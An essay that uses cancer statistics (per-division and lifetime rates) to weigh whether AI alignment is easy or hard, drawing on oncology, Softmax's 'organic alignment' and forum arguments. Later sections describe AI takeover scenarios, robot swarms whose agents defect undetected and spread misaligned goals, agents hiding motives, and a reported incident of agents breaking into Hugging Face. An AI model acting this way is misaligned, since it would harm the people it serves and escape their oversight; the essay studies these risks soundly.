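# What human cancer rates say about how hard AI alignment is

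## What the two cancer figures measure

Nearly all of the about 30 trillion cells in a human body behave in ways that keep the body alive. A cancer begins when one of those cells and its descendants stop doing so. They multiply without restraint and spread into tissue where they do not belong. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to act for the goals of the people it works for, and not for some other goal. Some people who think about AI have therefore looked to cancer, where parts stop serving the whole, for a hint about how hard alignment will be.

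Roughly one in twenty quadrillion cell divisions in a human life starts a cancer that a doctor later diagnoses (a quadrillion is a million billion). About four in ten Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point. Both figures are correct, but the low rate per division suggests that alignment may be easy, while the high rate per person suggests that it may be hard.

### How a cancer starts

When a cell divides, it copies its DNA and splits into two cells, each with a copy. This is how a fertilised egg becomes an adult, and how the adult replaces the cells that die every day. Copying errors are rare. *Molecular Biology of the Cell* (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002), a widely used textbook, puts the rate at about one mutation per gene in every million divisions.

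A mutation is a change in a cell's DNA that all the cell's descendants inherit. Most mutations make little difference, but a few, called driver mutations, help a cell multiply or survive where its neighbours would not. That cell and its descendants form a growing group called a clone. Once the clone is large, there is a fair chance that one of its members will acquire another driver mutation and start a faster-growing clone within it. New clones can keep arising this way for decades.

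One mutation is almost never enough to cause cancer. The incidence of most cancers climbs steeply with age. If a single mutation were enough, and had the same chance of occurring each year, people of twenty and people of seventy would run the same risk in any given year. Alberts and colleagues add more direct evidence from mice engineered to carry a single cancer-promoting mutation. These mice mostly show mild growth abnormalities and occasionally a few scattered benign tumours, while the vast majority of their cells stay non-cancerous. The textbook estimated that a full cancer needs mutations in perhaps ten genes or more.

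A benign tumour is a mass of overgrown cells that stays in one place, and a surgeon can usually cure it by cutting it out. It becomes a malignancy, or cancer, when its cells become able to invade the surrounding tissue. Such cells can usually also break loose, travel through the blood or lymph and start new tumours elsewhere.

A cancer's origin in a single cell matters for the counting. Biologists established this origin from cases such as chronic myelogenous leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. In almost all patients with the disease, the leukaemic cells carry a rearrangement in which pieces of chromosomes 9 and 22 have swapped places. The chromosomes have broken and rejoined at exactly the same spot in all of a patient's leukaemic cells, but that spot differs from patient to patient by a few hundred or a few thousand letters of DNA. The obvious explanation is that each patient's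 disease began with one accident in one cell.

A typical tumour contains about a billion cells by the time a doctor can detect it, which takes thirty doublings from a single cell. A per-division rate measures how often tumours start, so all of those cells count as one failure. Counting malignant cells instead would give a very different number, because a single tumour of that size makes up about one in thirty thousand of the body's cells.

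### The comparison with AI

Alberts and colleagues describe the healthy body as a strange society in which self-sacrifice is the rule. All the cells of a body share one genome, and only the germ cells, which produce eggs and sperm, can leave descendants after the body dies. A skin cell that does its job and dies without leaving descendants still helps to propagate copies of its own genes. Signals between cells control when each one rests, divides, specialises or dies. A cancerous clone escapes those controls, flourishes for a while at the expense of its neighbours, and eventually destroys the body it lives in.

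*Evolutionary foundations for cancer biology* (Aktipis and Nesse, 2013) describes the same thing as a conflict between two levels of natural selection. Inside one body, over months and years, selection favours any cell that copies itself faster, even if this harms the body, while over many generations it favours bodies that keep such cells in check. Aktipis and Nesse find it amazing that we do not all get cancer early in life, given how many cells a person replaces each day.

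In *Book Review*, a post about Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the worry that a superhuman AI might wipe out humanity as a by-product of pursuing whatever it values, unless people take extreme care to align its values with human ones. A tumour likewise kills its host without malice, as a by-product of growing, because what helps a clone of cells grow is no longer what keeps the person alive.

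The analogy is imperfect because Aaronson's AI pursues goals and a cell doesn't. Calling a cell "selfish" is only shorthand for what its mutations cause it to do. We can still count failures without settling how close the analogy is, as long as we define a failure and a trial, meaning one opportunity for failure. The two famous cancer figures define a failure in nearly the same way but define a trial very differently.

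### Counting by cell division

The best modern starting point for estimating how many times one person's cells divide is Sender and Milo's *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body* (2021). They combined the number, mass and lifespan of all the major cell types and found that the body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, give or take 20 billion. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021), an account of the same work for general readers, red blood cells and the cells lining the gut are among those replaced fastest. The body does not renew brain cells or heart muscle cells.

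A cell division turns one cell into two, so it adds exactly one cell. A body that stays the same size must therefore carry out one division for every cell that dies, and the daily number of replacements is also the daily number of divisions. The rest is multiplication:

330 billion divisions a day × 365 days × 80 years ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁵

which is 10¹⁶, or ten quadrillion, for any practical purpose. Growing up hardly changes it. Building an adult of 30 trillion cells from one egg takes at least 30 trillion divisions, but that is only about three months' worth of ordinary replacement.

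Alberts and colleagues had already printed 10¹⁶ as the estimate for a human lifetime in 2002, at a time when they took the body to have more than 10¹⁴ cells, at least three times the number that Sender and Milo use. Aktipis and Nesse quote 500 billion replacements a day, which over eighty years would come to about 1.5 × 10¹⁶. So the power of ten looks solid and the digit in front of it does not, which is good enough here, since nothing in the argument about AI turns on a factor of two. (A much smaller number would come from counting only the divisions of stem cells, the long-lived cells that renew a tissue and pass their mutations on.)

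The best-known calculation using the figure is in Robert Weinberg's foreword to DeGregori's *Adaptive Oncogenesis* (2018), a book about how cancers evolve inside the body. Weinberg, a cancer biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from 10¹⁶ divisions per life and treats each as an opportunity for a genetic disaster. Since about 20 percent of people in "our society" die of cancer, he concludes that only about one division in "almost" 10¹⁷ gives rise to a lethal cancer. He offers this as a sign of how well the body's layers of defence work.

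Weinberg's figure of "almost" 10¹⁷ divisions per lethal cancer is rounded up generously. If one person in five dies of cancer, and a lifetime involves 10¹⁶ divisions, then there is one lethal cancer per 5 × 10¹⁶ divisions, half as many divisions as 10¹⁷. Counting deaths also gives a lower rate than counting diagnoses would. DeGregori says in the book's introduction that about 40 percent of people in industrialised countries develop cancer and that close to half of them die of it. Using 40 percent instead of 20 gives one cancer per 2.5 × 10¹⁶ divisions. Weinberg's point would hold even if his figure were wrong by a factor of a thousand, but comparing the figure from his foreword with a 40 percent lifetime risk mixes deaths with diagnoses.

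Any such rate is also an average over tissues that have little in common, so no typical cell has the average per-division risk. Sender and Milo report that close to 90 percent of the cells the body replaces each day are blood cells. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) projects about 2.11 million new cancers in the United States in 2026, of which about 192,000, or 9 percent, are leukaemias, lymphomas and myelomas. Together, these figures imply that a division that yields a blood cell is roughly ninety times less likely to start a diagnosed cancer than a division anywhere else. This is a rough inference from two datasets not designed for the purpose, but the difference would still be large even if the estimate were well off.

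### Counting by lifetime

Lifetime risk, in the definition that the American Cancer Society gives in *Lifetime Risk of Developing or Dying From Cancer*, is the chance that a person will receive a cancer diagnosis, or will die of cancer, between birth and death. These are separate risks and the society reports them separately. Its newest figures are in the American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026):

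| United States | Diagnosis of cancer | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 39.2% | 17.7% |
| Women | 38.7% | 16.4% |

About four in ten people are diagnosed with cancer at some point, and about one in six die of it, so fewer than half of those who get cancer die of it. Treatment explains part of the gap. Americans diagnosed with cancer are now 70 percent as likely to live another five years as comparable people in the general population, up from 49 percent in the mid-1970s.

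The 39 percent excludes basal cell and squamous cell skin cancers but includes melanoma, which is much more dangerous. Alberts and colleagues describe basal cell cancer as only locally invasive, rarely spreading, and usually easy for a surgeon to remove completely. It is still malignant by the definition above because it invades. The figure also excludes in situ cancers other than those of the bladder. In situ cancers have not yet grown beyond the layer of cells where they began. For 2026 the American Cancer Society expects about 60,730 in situ cancers of the milk ducts in women and 122,680 in situ melanomas, which together would add almost 9 percent to the year's new cases. The figure also omits tumours that are never found.

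Figures from elsewhere look inconsistent with the American ones until one sees how the statisticians built them. Nearly one in two people born in the United Kingdom in 1961 will get a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK. That also leaves out non-melanoma skin cancer, but it follows one generation through life, and Cancer Research UK had to project the later part, using cases observed up to 2018. The American statisticians instead take the rates of a few recent years at every age and string them together into one imaginary life. (They skip 2020, when the pandemic disrupted diagnosis.)

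*Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung et al., 2026) puts the worldwide lifetime risk of developing cancer at one in five. Its total of 20.6 million new cases in 2024 includes about 1.1 million non-melanoma skin cancers. The American Cancer Society reported when the study came out that the risk of dying of cancer is one in nine for men and one in thirteen for women. The risk of developing cancer is about twice as high in the United States as in the world as a whole. People in poorer countries more often die of something else before the ages at which cancer is common, and health services there find fewer of the cancers that do occur. These differences, rather than a difference in how readily cells become cancerous, presumably explain most of the gap.

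Lifetime cancer risk also changes over time, so it is not a constant of human biology. In 2008, Carl Zimmer's *Evolved for Cancer?* in Scientific American gave the chance of a diagnosis as 39 percent for American women and 45 percent for American men. The women's figure has barely changed since then, but the men's has dropped by about six percentage points. Men's cells presumably divide as often as they did in 2008, but habits such as smoking have changed, and so has the way doctors look for cancer.

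### One fact counted two ways

A short formula connects the two counts. Let *p* be the chance that a given division starts a malignancy, *N* the number of divisions in a life, and *P* the chance that the person gets at least one malignancy. The chance that one division does no such harm is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *N* of them pass without harm is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. Whatever remains is the chance of cancer:

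P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When *p* is tiny and *N* is huge, this is very nearly

P ≈ 1 − exp(−pN)

where exp is the exponential function. The product *pN* has a plain meaning: it is the average number of malignancies per life. To get *P* = 0.4, exp(−*pN*) has to equal 0.6, and that requires *pN* to be about 0.51. With *N* = 10¹⁶, then, *p* is about 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, or one malignancy in about 2 × 10¹⁶ divisions. This is the "one in twenty quadrillion" of the opening.

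Simple division gave one in 2.5 × 10¹⁶, which differs from the formula's result because a person can get cancer more than once. A lifetime risk of 40 percent means that forty in a hundred people had at least one cancer, but it doesn't include how many cancers they had in total. If malignancies struck at random at an average of 0.51 per life, then of every hundred people about sixty would have none, thirty-one would have one, eight would have two, and one or two would have more. The forty people with cancer would have 51 cancers between them. The formula includes the repeat cancers that dividing 0.4 by 10¹⁶ leaves out. Simple division does give the literal count for Weinberg's lethal cancers, because a person can die of cancer only once.

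The formula also shows how a minute *p* and a large *P* can sit together without strain. Here is what happens to the lifetime risk when *p* stays at 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ and only the number of divisions changes:

| Divisions (N) | Average malignancies (pN) | Chance of at least one (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.51 | 40% |
| 10¹⁷ | 5.1 | 99.4% |

(This is arithmetic for a fixed *p*, not a forecast for larger animals.) Every row has the same reliability per division, yet cancer would be very rare in the top row and almost universal in the bottom row. So we can't tell from *p* alone how common cancer is, or from *P* alone whether the individual parts are extremely reliable or just very few.

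The formula's assumptions don't hold in real bodies, which affects the meaning of *p* more than the arithmetic. The simple formula gives every division the same chance of starting a cancer. If that were true, and divisions happened at a steady pace over eighty years, well over half of all cancers would appear before the age of fifty. But according to the American Cancer Society, 88 percent of Americans diagnosed with cancer are fifty or older. A division in an old cell line that already carries several driver mutations is far more dangerous than one in a fresh cell line. The formula can account for this if *pN* is replaced with the sum of all the separate small risks, but *p* is then only their average. Risk also differs between people. When it is concentrated in some of them, such as smokers, more of the cancers occur in the same people, so the average *p* has to be somewhat higher than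 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 40 percent of the population to be diagnosed.

### Rarity "per cell existence-moment"

An early exchange about AI that contrasted the two counts took place in 2010 in the comments of an online forum. One participant was writing in character as Clippy, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips (a stock example of a misaligned machine). Somebody asked what would happen if two Clippies disagreed. Clippy answered that they don't, any more than a person's bone cells might disagree with their skin cells. Another user asked whether Clippy had heard of cancer, and Clippy asked in return whether that user had heard how common cancer is "per cell existence-moment".

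That is very nearly the optimist's count, but a cell existence-moment is one cell existing for one moment, not a cell division. Nobody in the exchange specified how long a moment is. If it is a year, 30 trillion cells over eighty years make 2.4 × 10¹⁵ moments, and a cancer starts in about one in five quadrillion of them. If it is a second, the rate is about thirty million times lower for the same bodies with the same cancers. Shorter moments can make the rate as low as one likes, but multiplying it by the matching number of moments always gives half a malignancy per life. A cell division is a better unit than a moment because it is an event that can go wrong.

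The reply also changed the claim. Clippy had said that copies with the same goal never disagree, and a single tumour disproves that for cells. The cancer rate supports only the weaker claim that they hardly ever disagree.

Another commenter in the thread objected that even healthy cells in the same body compete for space and nutrients, and that cells have no preferences, so it is misleading to say they agree or disagree. When asked elsewhere in the discussion why copies with identical goals should agree on how to achieve them, Clippy conceded that identical goals would not guarantee agreement. Instead, whenever two copies met, they would compare what each had learned since they separated and reconcile their knowledge and values. Two cells that have diverged through mutation have no way to do this.

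## The case that the body is an alignment success

The rate of one cancer in twenty quadrillion cell divisions could be low because the body is good at preventing cancer, or because there was little to go wrong. Weinberg credited the body's layers of defence. To check this, we need an estimate of how much cancer there would be with fewer layers.

### If one mutation were enough

Calabrese and Shibata (2010), in *A simple algebraic cancer equation*, start from a normal rate of about one mutation per billion letters of DNA in each division. A gene about a thousand letters long then mutates roughly once in a million divisions, which agrees with the textbook figure from Alberts and colleagues. Suppose that a mutation in one particular gene were all a cancer needed. Over a lifetime there would be

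10¹⁶ divisions × 10⁻⁶ mutations per division = 10¹⁰ mutations

in that gene, and so ten billion cancers per person, or about four every second. The real average is about half a malignancy per life, which is twenty billion times lower.

This baseline is rough and could be too low or too high. The one-in-a-million figure counts only the mutations left after cells have corrected most of their copying errors, so a body with no defences at all would get more cancers. But not every mutation in a gene would have the effect that a cancer needs. The calculation also assumes that a cancer can start at any division, although most divisions produce cells that the body soon discards. If these two overestimates together account for a factor of a thousand, correcting them would still leave ten million cancers per person.

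At the other extreme, a cancer might need six particular mutations, all in the same division. Calabrese and Shibata put the chance of that at 10⁻³⁶, and even 10¹⁶ divisions would then produce no cancers in the whole history of the human species. Real cells lie in between because they can collect the mutations one at a time over decades. For the colon, with *P* as the chance of cancer and *S* as the number of stem cells, the Calabrese and Shibata equation is

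P = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − u)^d)^k)^S

The innermost term of the formula, (1 − *u*)^*d*, is the chance that a line of stem cells gets through *d* divisions without a particular mutation, where *u* is the mutation rate. Subtracting that from one gives the chance that the line has the mutation, and raising the result to the power *k* gives the chance that it has all *k* of the mutations needed for cancer. The rest of the formula turns this tiny chance per stem cell into the chance that at least one of the *S* stem cells becomes cancerous, using the same step that connected the two cancer counts earlier.

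Calabrese and Shibata give the colon 120 million stem cells, each dividing every four days. They set *u* at three per million divisions, because a mutation in any of three genes might do for each step. With those values, this is what their equation implies by the age of eighty for different values of *k*:

| Mutations needed (k) | Average number of stem cells with all of them | Chance of at least one |
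|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | practically 100% |
| 2 | 56,000 | practically 100% |
| 3 | 1,200 | practically 100% |
| 4 | 26 | practically 100% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.012 | 1.2% |

Each extra mutation that a cancer needs cuts the number of cancerous stem cells by a factor of about 46. Calabrese and Shibata assume that ordinary colorectal cancer needs six mutations. People with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes colon cancer early in life, are born with one of these mutations in every cell, and lowering the required number from six to five reproduces the earlier age at which they get cancer.

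This equation includes no immune system, and no clone in it outgrows its neighbours before it has the full set of mutations. The need for several mutations can therefore explain most of the gap between ten billion cancers and half a cancer without active policing. The equation doesn't establish whether this happens in real colons, because Calabrese and Shibata chose the number of mutations and of stem cells to fit the known rise of colorectal cancer with age. Five mutations and forty stem cells per crypt (the small pits that line the colon) fit about as well as six mutations and eight stem cells, if each mutation has to hit one specific gene. They say that a model with this much freedom can fit almost any data.

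### Compared with machines

Nobody builds a machine whose failures we could count per cell division, so a comparison with engineering depends heavily on the unit.

| Failure | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A malignancy starts | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | per cell division |
| A malignancy starts | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | per hour of a person's life |
| A letter of DNA mutates | 10⁻⁹ | per letter per division |
| A system failure destroys an airliner (design target) | 10⁻⁷ | per flight hour |
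| A hard disk cannot read back a block of data (typical specification) | 10⁻¹⁵ | per bit read |

The airliner figure is what American regulators had in mind for all such system failures combined. They assumed an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each of them one failure per billion flight hours. The disk figure is a limit manufacturers commonly set for business drives. Both are design targets, whereas the cancer figures are observed rates.

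The safety target for an airliner allows its systems to destroy it at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A human body starts cancers at about seven times that hourly rate, or two to three times if we count only fatal cancers at American rates. So a whole body is not obviously more reliable than a whole aircraft. The body would look two billion times better if we compared its rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ per cell division directly with the airliner's target, but only because a flight hour is a much larger unit of activity than a cell division.

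A cell copies its DNA about a million times less accurately than a disk returns its data, yet the body gets through 10¹⁶ divisions with an average of half a malignancy. An optimist about AI should care more that the body achieves this with error-prone parts than about how low the per-division rate is, because nobody expects to build AI systems that never make a mistake.

### How a body keeps its cells in line

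Athena Aktipis, who wrote the 2013 paper with Nesse, is a psychologist at Arizona State University who studies cooperation in everything from cells to human societies. In a 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Athena Aktipis on why cancer is actually one of the fundamental phenomena*, she says the opposite of cancer is "us", meaning a working multicellular body. In her account, bodies became possible when cells began to do five things, all of which break down in cancer: hold back from dividing, die when they should, pass resources to one another, split up the work, and look after the space between them.

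Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the standard objection to any theory of this sort. A group of cooperators does well until a cheat appears, takes the benefits without contributing, and leaves more descendants than the rest. He asked why that doesn't ruin bodies. Aktipis replied that it does happen in bodies. She said 30 to 50 percent of people develop cancer at some point, "so it is a problem", and then described how bodies contain it.

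Wiblin had credited the immune system, and Aktipis added two kinds of policing that work closer to the cell. Inside the cell, a gene called TP53 responds to signs of trouble, such as a growing number of mutations or badly made proteins. It can stop the cell from dividing and start repairs, and if the repairs fail, it can make the cell kill itself. Neighbouring cells also do some policing, because a cell needs signals from them to survive and divide. The immune system works throughout the body and catches some of what the other two miss.

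The weakness of this arrangement is that a cell becomes far more likely to turn cancerous if it loses TP53, because so much information passes through that gene. People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who inherit only one working copy, are extremely prone to cancer. Wiblin asked why evolution would rely so heavily on one gene. Aktipis suggested that the same behaviour can be right in one place and wrong in another. Cells have to multiply and move about to heal a wound, but it is dangerous when they do so in healthy tissue, so the body has to bring together information from many sources to tell the two situations apart. An overseer of AI agents often has the same difficulty, since deleting files could be part of the task or an act of sabotage.

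In Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* (2021), Aktipis calls cooperation between cells "wildly successful despite the persistence of cellular cheating". She is judging success by the spread of many-celled life across the planet. Cooperation can meet that standard even with a great deal of cancer, so cellular cheating can still be a problem.

Her subject is biology, but the argument can be extended to AI. Trillions of cells work together in a human body for decades, even though each one makes errors and could multiply faster by breaking the rules. This is possible because nearly all of them cooperate by default and several layers of policing deal with the exceptions. In principle, a large population of AI agents might work the same way, even if no agent is perfectly reliable.

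This argument supports a much weaker claim than "alignment is easy". The cells and molecules that police a body have roughly the same abilities as the cells they police, so the argument doesn't show whether people could control a single AI much more capable than they are. It also doesn't show how to give an AI good defaults. Cells get theirs from a shared genome and hundreds of millions of years of selection among whole bodies. AI developers can't rely on that kind of selection, because it would mean letting whole civilisations fail until one succeeded.

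### Organic alignment

Softmax, a small research company in San Francisco, uses the body as its model for AI. Its chief executive, Emmett Shear, founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. Softmax's April 2025 mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines "organic alignment" as what happens when individuals who depend on each other adopt their group's flourishing as a shared goal. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do very different things but, on Softmax's account, share at a deeper level the goal of keeping the organism well.

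Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical alignment", its name for making a system follow a set of rules or a person's intentions, as most AI companies do. This works until the rules or the person are wrong, which will happen more often the smarter the system is. Softmax's alternative is to put many AI agents into simple game-like worlds where they learn from each other by trial and reward. Once small groups have learned to work as one, they become the members of larger groups, and so on up to a scale at which they could join with people.

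In a Twitter exchange, Shear said that failures of organic alignment look like cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. A cancer starts in one part and has to grow before it threatens the whole, while a coup takes over the controls that everything else obeys. The drawback of organic alignment, Shear said, is that every agent has to keep aligning itself all the time and can go wrong at any step. He said that scaling it up requires cells that generally try to stay aligned and are good at it, along with an immune system for when they fail. He also said that an AI trying to turn itself into a singleton, a single agent in charge of everything, has already become cancerous.

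Shear was describing what the failures would be like, so a per-division cancer rate can't show that he is right. His critic in that exchange guessed that organic alignment might lower the risk of large failures by accepting more small ones, but wasn't sure Shear would agree. If that is the trade, a high lifetime risk of cancer doesn't count against Softmax's approach, as long as the failures stay small. In the body they often grow large, and about one American in six dies of cancer.

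The same critic thought evolution's frequent use of this method was weak evidence in its favor. Evolution can't design anything from the top down, so it would have arrived at cooperating parts whether or not central control works better. This seems right. A body shows that organic alignment can work, but not that the alternatives work less well. The body is also a less gentle model than the word "organic" suggests, since it kills cells that stop cooperating.

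The critic worried mainly that attackers might have too great an advantage over defenders, in which case the immune system in Shear's plan would be "paper thin" and would mostly give people a false sense of security. Shear answered that bodies rely on both good defaults and an immune system, but how bodies manage doesn't settle whether AI defenders could keep up.

Cancer cells could in principle spread from one person to another like an infection, but contagious cancer is very rare. The best-known exception is in Tasmanian devils, which have little genetic diversity and pass on tumour cells by biting each other. Viruses and bacteria, however, still make people ill all the time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Aktipis suggests that this is because cells from another human body are one specific kind of threat, against which specific defences could evolve, whereas pathogens come in a great many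 species that attack in different ways. AI systems that change greatly from year to year look more like pathogens, so the rarity of contagious cancer gives little reason to expect that aligning them will be easy.

Cancer cells can be very good at staying aligned with each other while harming the person they live in. This is a further difficulty for the claim in Softmax's *Who we are* that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with people are the kinds that stay aligned with each other. As Aktipis explains in Scientific American, cancer cells can supply one another with growth factors and help one another hide from the immune system. One study found that clumps of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times more likely to start new tumours than single cells were. A test of teamwork among AI agents therefore has to include the interests of the people outside the team.

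### What Softmax has done in 2026

Softmax has since published a more guarded version of the analogy in *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay on its website. Agarwal still prefers a world of many limited agents that hold each other in check to a world with one all-powerful AI that developers have a single chance to get right. But Agarwal says that a cooperative world of many agents would mirror the alignment found in many-celled life, and that this is "not necessarily a good thing", given that life's "disastrous cancers" and the wars and cruelties of human societies. Agarwal adds that an arms race between the agents might make them develop the ability to defect and hide their motives faster, and that they could get stuck in group behaviour that is harder to steer. The concern about an arms race is close to the critic's worry about attack and defence.

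A visitor to Softmax now mostly finds multiplayer games in which people and their AI coding agents compete in leagues, although the company says all its work still serves organic alignment. It justifies the games by arguing that developers mostly train AI on fixed, single-player problems, while real alignment has to work in a social world that keeps changing. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes games in which agents score as a team. The company can shuffle agents at random between teams to see which ones make their teams do better than expected. This is a sensible way to measure teamwork, but it doesn't by itself measure whether an agent would stay loyal to people when it could gain by being disloyal.

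In October 2026 Shear and his co-founder David Bloomin added two essays. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists them as "Origins of Trust", which is about two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and "The Field of AI Alignment", which surveys the main approaches and their weaknesses.

### The parable of the super-cells

A 2026 forum essay uses the same biology to argue against building superintelligence at all. It opens with a parable about a colony of bacteria that is short of food, long before animals existed. Some of the bacteria worry about a "super-cell" that would escape the limits on its size and growth, never age, and divide forever. Others reply that ordinary cells could trade with super-cells, or that good cells could use them against their enemies. The worried bacteria answer that a super-cell would have no reason to trade with cells it could eat, and that some group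 would always be tempted to create one before its rivals did.

The super-cells stand for both cancer and superintelligence. The author points out that the worriers' prediction did not come true, because the world is not full of super-cells. Ordinary cells filled it by joining into bodies, with far closer cooperation and far better policing than any colony of bacteria had. These bodies did things that no single enlarged cell could have done, such as travel to the moon. The author concludes that people should likewise get better at working together instead of creating an intelligence that they "would surely fail to control".

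The author hopes for cooperation among people but is deeply pessimistic about controlling a superintelligence, so he or she should not be counted among those who think AI alignment is easy. An obvious objection to the analogy is that a superintelligence would outclass a human by far more than a cancer cell outclasses a normal one. The essay replies that a superintelligence should be compared with the whole of human civilisation, just as a tumour faces a whole body and not one cell. That improves the analogy, but it assumes that civilisation can act as one body, which the author admits would not be simple to achieve.

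One commenter replied that cancer "loses to malthus" rather than to normal cells. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a population tends to outgrow its food supply, and on this view a cancer ends because it uses up the body it lives on. The author accepted that this happens but added that healthy bodies also catch many faulty cells before they multiply out of control, and that treatment defeats some of the cancers that get through.

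Both are right about different cancers. When the body destroys a faulty cell early, or a surgeon removes a tumour in time, the rest of the body survives. But when a tumour runs out of resources because the patient has died, the normal cells die too, so such cases can't be counted as successes. An AI that stopped growing only after using up the resources people live on would be a case of this second kind.

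## The case that the body is an alignment failure

When a tumour kills someone, it also kills trillions of cells that were working normally. The ten quadrillion divisions that went well don't help that person if one division started a cancer that nobody could stop. On the alarmed reading, alignment is for the benefit of the whole, so we should judge the body by how often the whole person comes to harm. About four in ten Americans get a cancer diagnosis.

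That figure looks worse given how well the body's cells cooperate. At a talk covered in Harvard Gazette's *Harvard talk envisions path to containing cancer* (2018), Aktipis described the cooperation among a person's 30 trillion cells as far beyond anything a human society could achieve, and she called cancer an inevitable by-product of it. Zimmer wrote in Scientific American that natural selection, which produced the eye and the immune system, has favoured some defences against cancer but lacks the power to eliminate it. On the alarmed reading, hundreds of millions of years of selection have left the best cooperators we know of with this much cancer, so AI developers should not expect to do better in a few decades.

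Aktipis herself seems calmer about it. A picture of a cactus with growths that looked like cancer helped draw her to the subject, and she pointed out that such plants keep growing and surviving.

### Cancer as a trap for cooperators

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander used cancer as an example in a 2014 essay about why groups often end up with results that none of their members want. In each of his examples, some competitors gain an edge by sacrificing something everybody values. The others must do the same or lose, and in the end they are all about as competitive as before, but the valued thing is gone. Arms races and the pollution of a shared lake both follow this pattern.

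Cancer is ninth on Alexander's list. The cells of a body are supposed to pool their resources, but a cell that uses them to copy itself leaves more descendants, which crowd out the other cells until the body dies. He adds that some cells in a tumour may then do the same at the expense of the rest of the tumour, which slows its growth. He writes that only the immune system keeps the incentive to turn cancerous in check, but cells also suppress cancer in themselves and their neighbours.

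Alexander argues that new technology will create more traps like the one in his cancer example, and that the best way out is for everyone to coordinate as if they were one organism. He gives no figure in the example for how common cancer is, so he shouldn't be cited as drawing a conclusion about AI from the cancer rate.

One commenter objected that, by his logic, the first many-celled organisms would inevitably have gone back to single cells. Another blogger replied in 2019 with a list of traps that people mostly avoid, and noted that most people die of something other than cancer and that almost all cells aren't cancerous. Both facts are true, but the first is much less comforting than the second, because about one American in six dies of cancer.

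Alexander doesn't believe that the cheats must win, either. In his fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), the Goddess of Cancer commands all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival keeps persuading them that they can multiply better by cooperating, first as bodies, then as packs and villages, and finally as civilisations. When the Goddess of Cancer calls on the cells inside animals to rebel, many do and tumours grow, but other cells refuse. The story ends with people spreading across the stars, free of her commands.

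### Thought cancers in robot swarms

A forum post about swarms of humanoid robots compares AI to cancer much more directly. Its author imagines robots, each like a cell in a body, that build dams, power plants, data centres and more robots. The author conjectures that some robot will sooner or later abandon the shared goal undetected by the swarm's defences. If that robot can copy itself, its copies may starve the rest of resources. The author calls this a "thought cancer" and expects it even in swarms that start out aligned. The main evidence is that cancer still kills about 10 million people a year, around 15 percent of all deaths, even though immune systems have been evolving for more than 200 million years.

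The author suggests four ways a thought cancer could start:

- A robot meets a situation so unlike its training that its reasoning goes wrong.
- The blueprint for new robots becomes corrupted, which is the closest match to a mutation.
- A robot runs for so long without a reset that it drifts away from its goal.
- An enemy tampers with it.

In the first case, the author thinks the fault could become contagious, with one robot changing the goals of its neighbours. The robots could then be worse off than a body, because a fault that spread by communication could take over robots that already exist. A cell passes its mutations only to its own descendants, so a tumour has to grow by division.

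All of this depends on the swarm failing to notice the faulty robot. Another forum discussion raised the question of whether real cancers can hide that well. It began with a commenter's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Aktipis. The commenter called cancer "essentially a multicellular alignment problem" and inferred that no single fix will make every cell cooperate. A complete cure, the commenter guessed, would need something like tiny robots that find and treat individual cancer cells.

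Somebody replied that the body already makes these. They are lymphocytes, the white blood cells that inspect other cells. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface. A cancer cell has many mutations, so it displays abnormal fragments, and if it stops displaying anything, lymphocytes can detect that too. A third participant answered that some cancer cell might still happen to look exactly like a healthy cell. The person who had brought up lymphocytes thought this was impossible, because a cancer cell can't stop its random mutations.

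Tumours do get past the immune system, but if the defender is right, they leave traces that a better detector could use. The swarms post assumes that some faulty robots would leave no traces.

### Do cells have the easier job?

The inference from bodies to robots requires a reason to think that robots won't do better than cells. The post doesn't give one, but the most natural reason is that cells have the easier job. Nearly all the cells in a body share one genome, they live or die together, and selection has refined their cooperation for a very long time. If four in ten people get cancer even under these conditions, AI systems under less favorable conditions should fail more often.

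This would be a good argument if AI were worse off on every point. It isn't.

A human cell has six billion letters of DNA and miscopies about one in a billion, so it picks up about six mutations each time it divides, and the genomes in a body are only nearly identical. Copies of an AI model can be identical to the last bit, and a computer can confirm this by comparing a short code calculated from each file, so a corrupted blueprint is probably the easiest of the four thought cancers to prevent.

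But being identical doesn't give AI agents a common interest with people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), the host brought up a report that some of the agents had sacrificed themselves for the rest. His guest Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety, answered that the agents are clones of one model, so each can easily regard the others as itself. If he is right, the agents were united in the way cells are, but their unity served the swarm and not the people who ran it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a related warning that agents which are safe individually often don't make a safe group.

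Shared fate is a weaker restraint than it sounds, even in the body. A tumour grows although it will die with its host, because cells can't foresee anything. Unlike a cancer cell, an AI that plans ahead might refrain from destroying something it depends on, but it might also work to end that dependence first.

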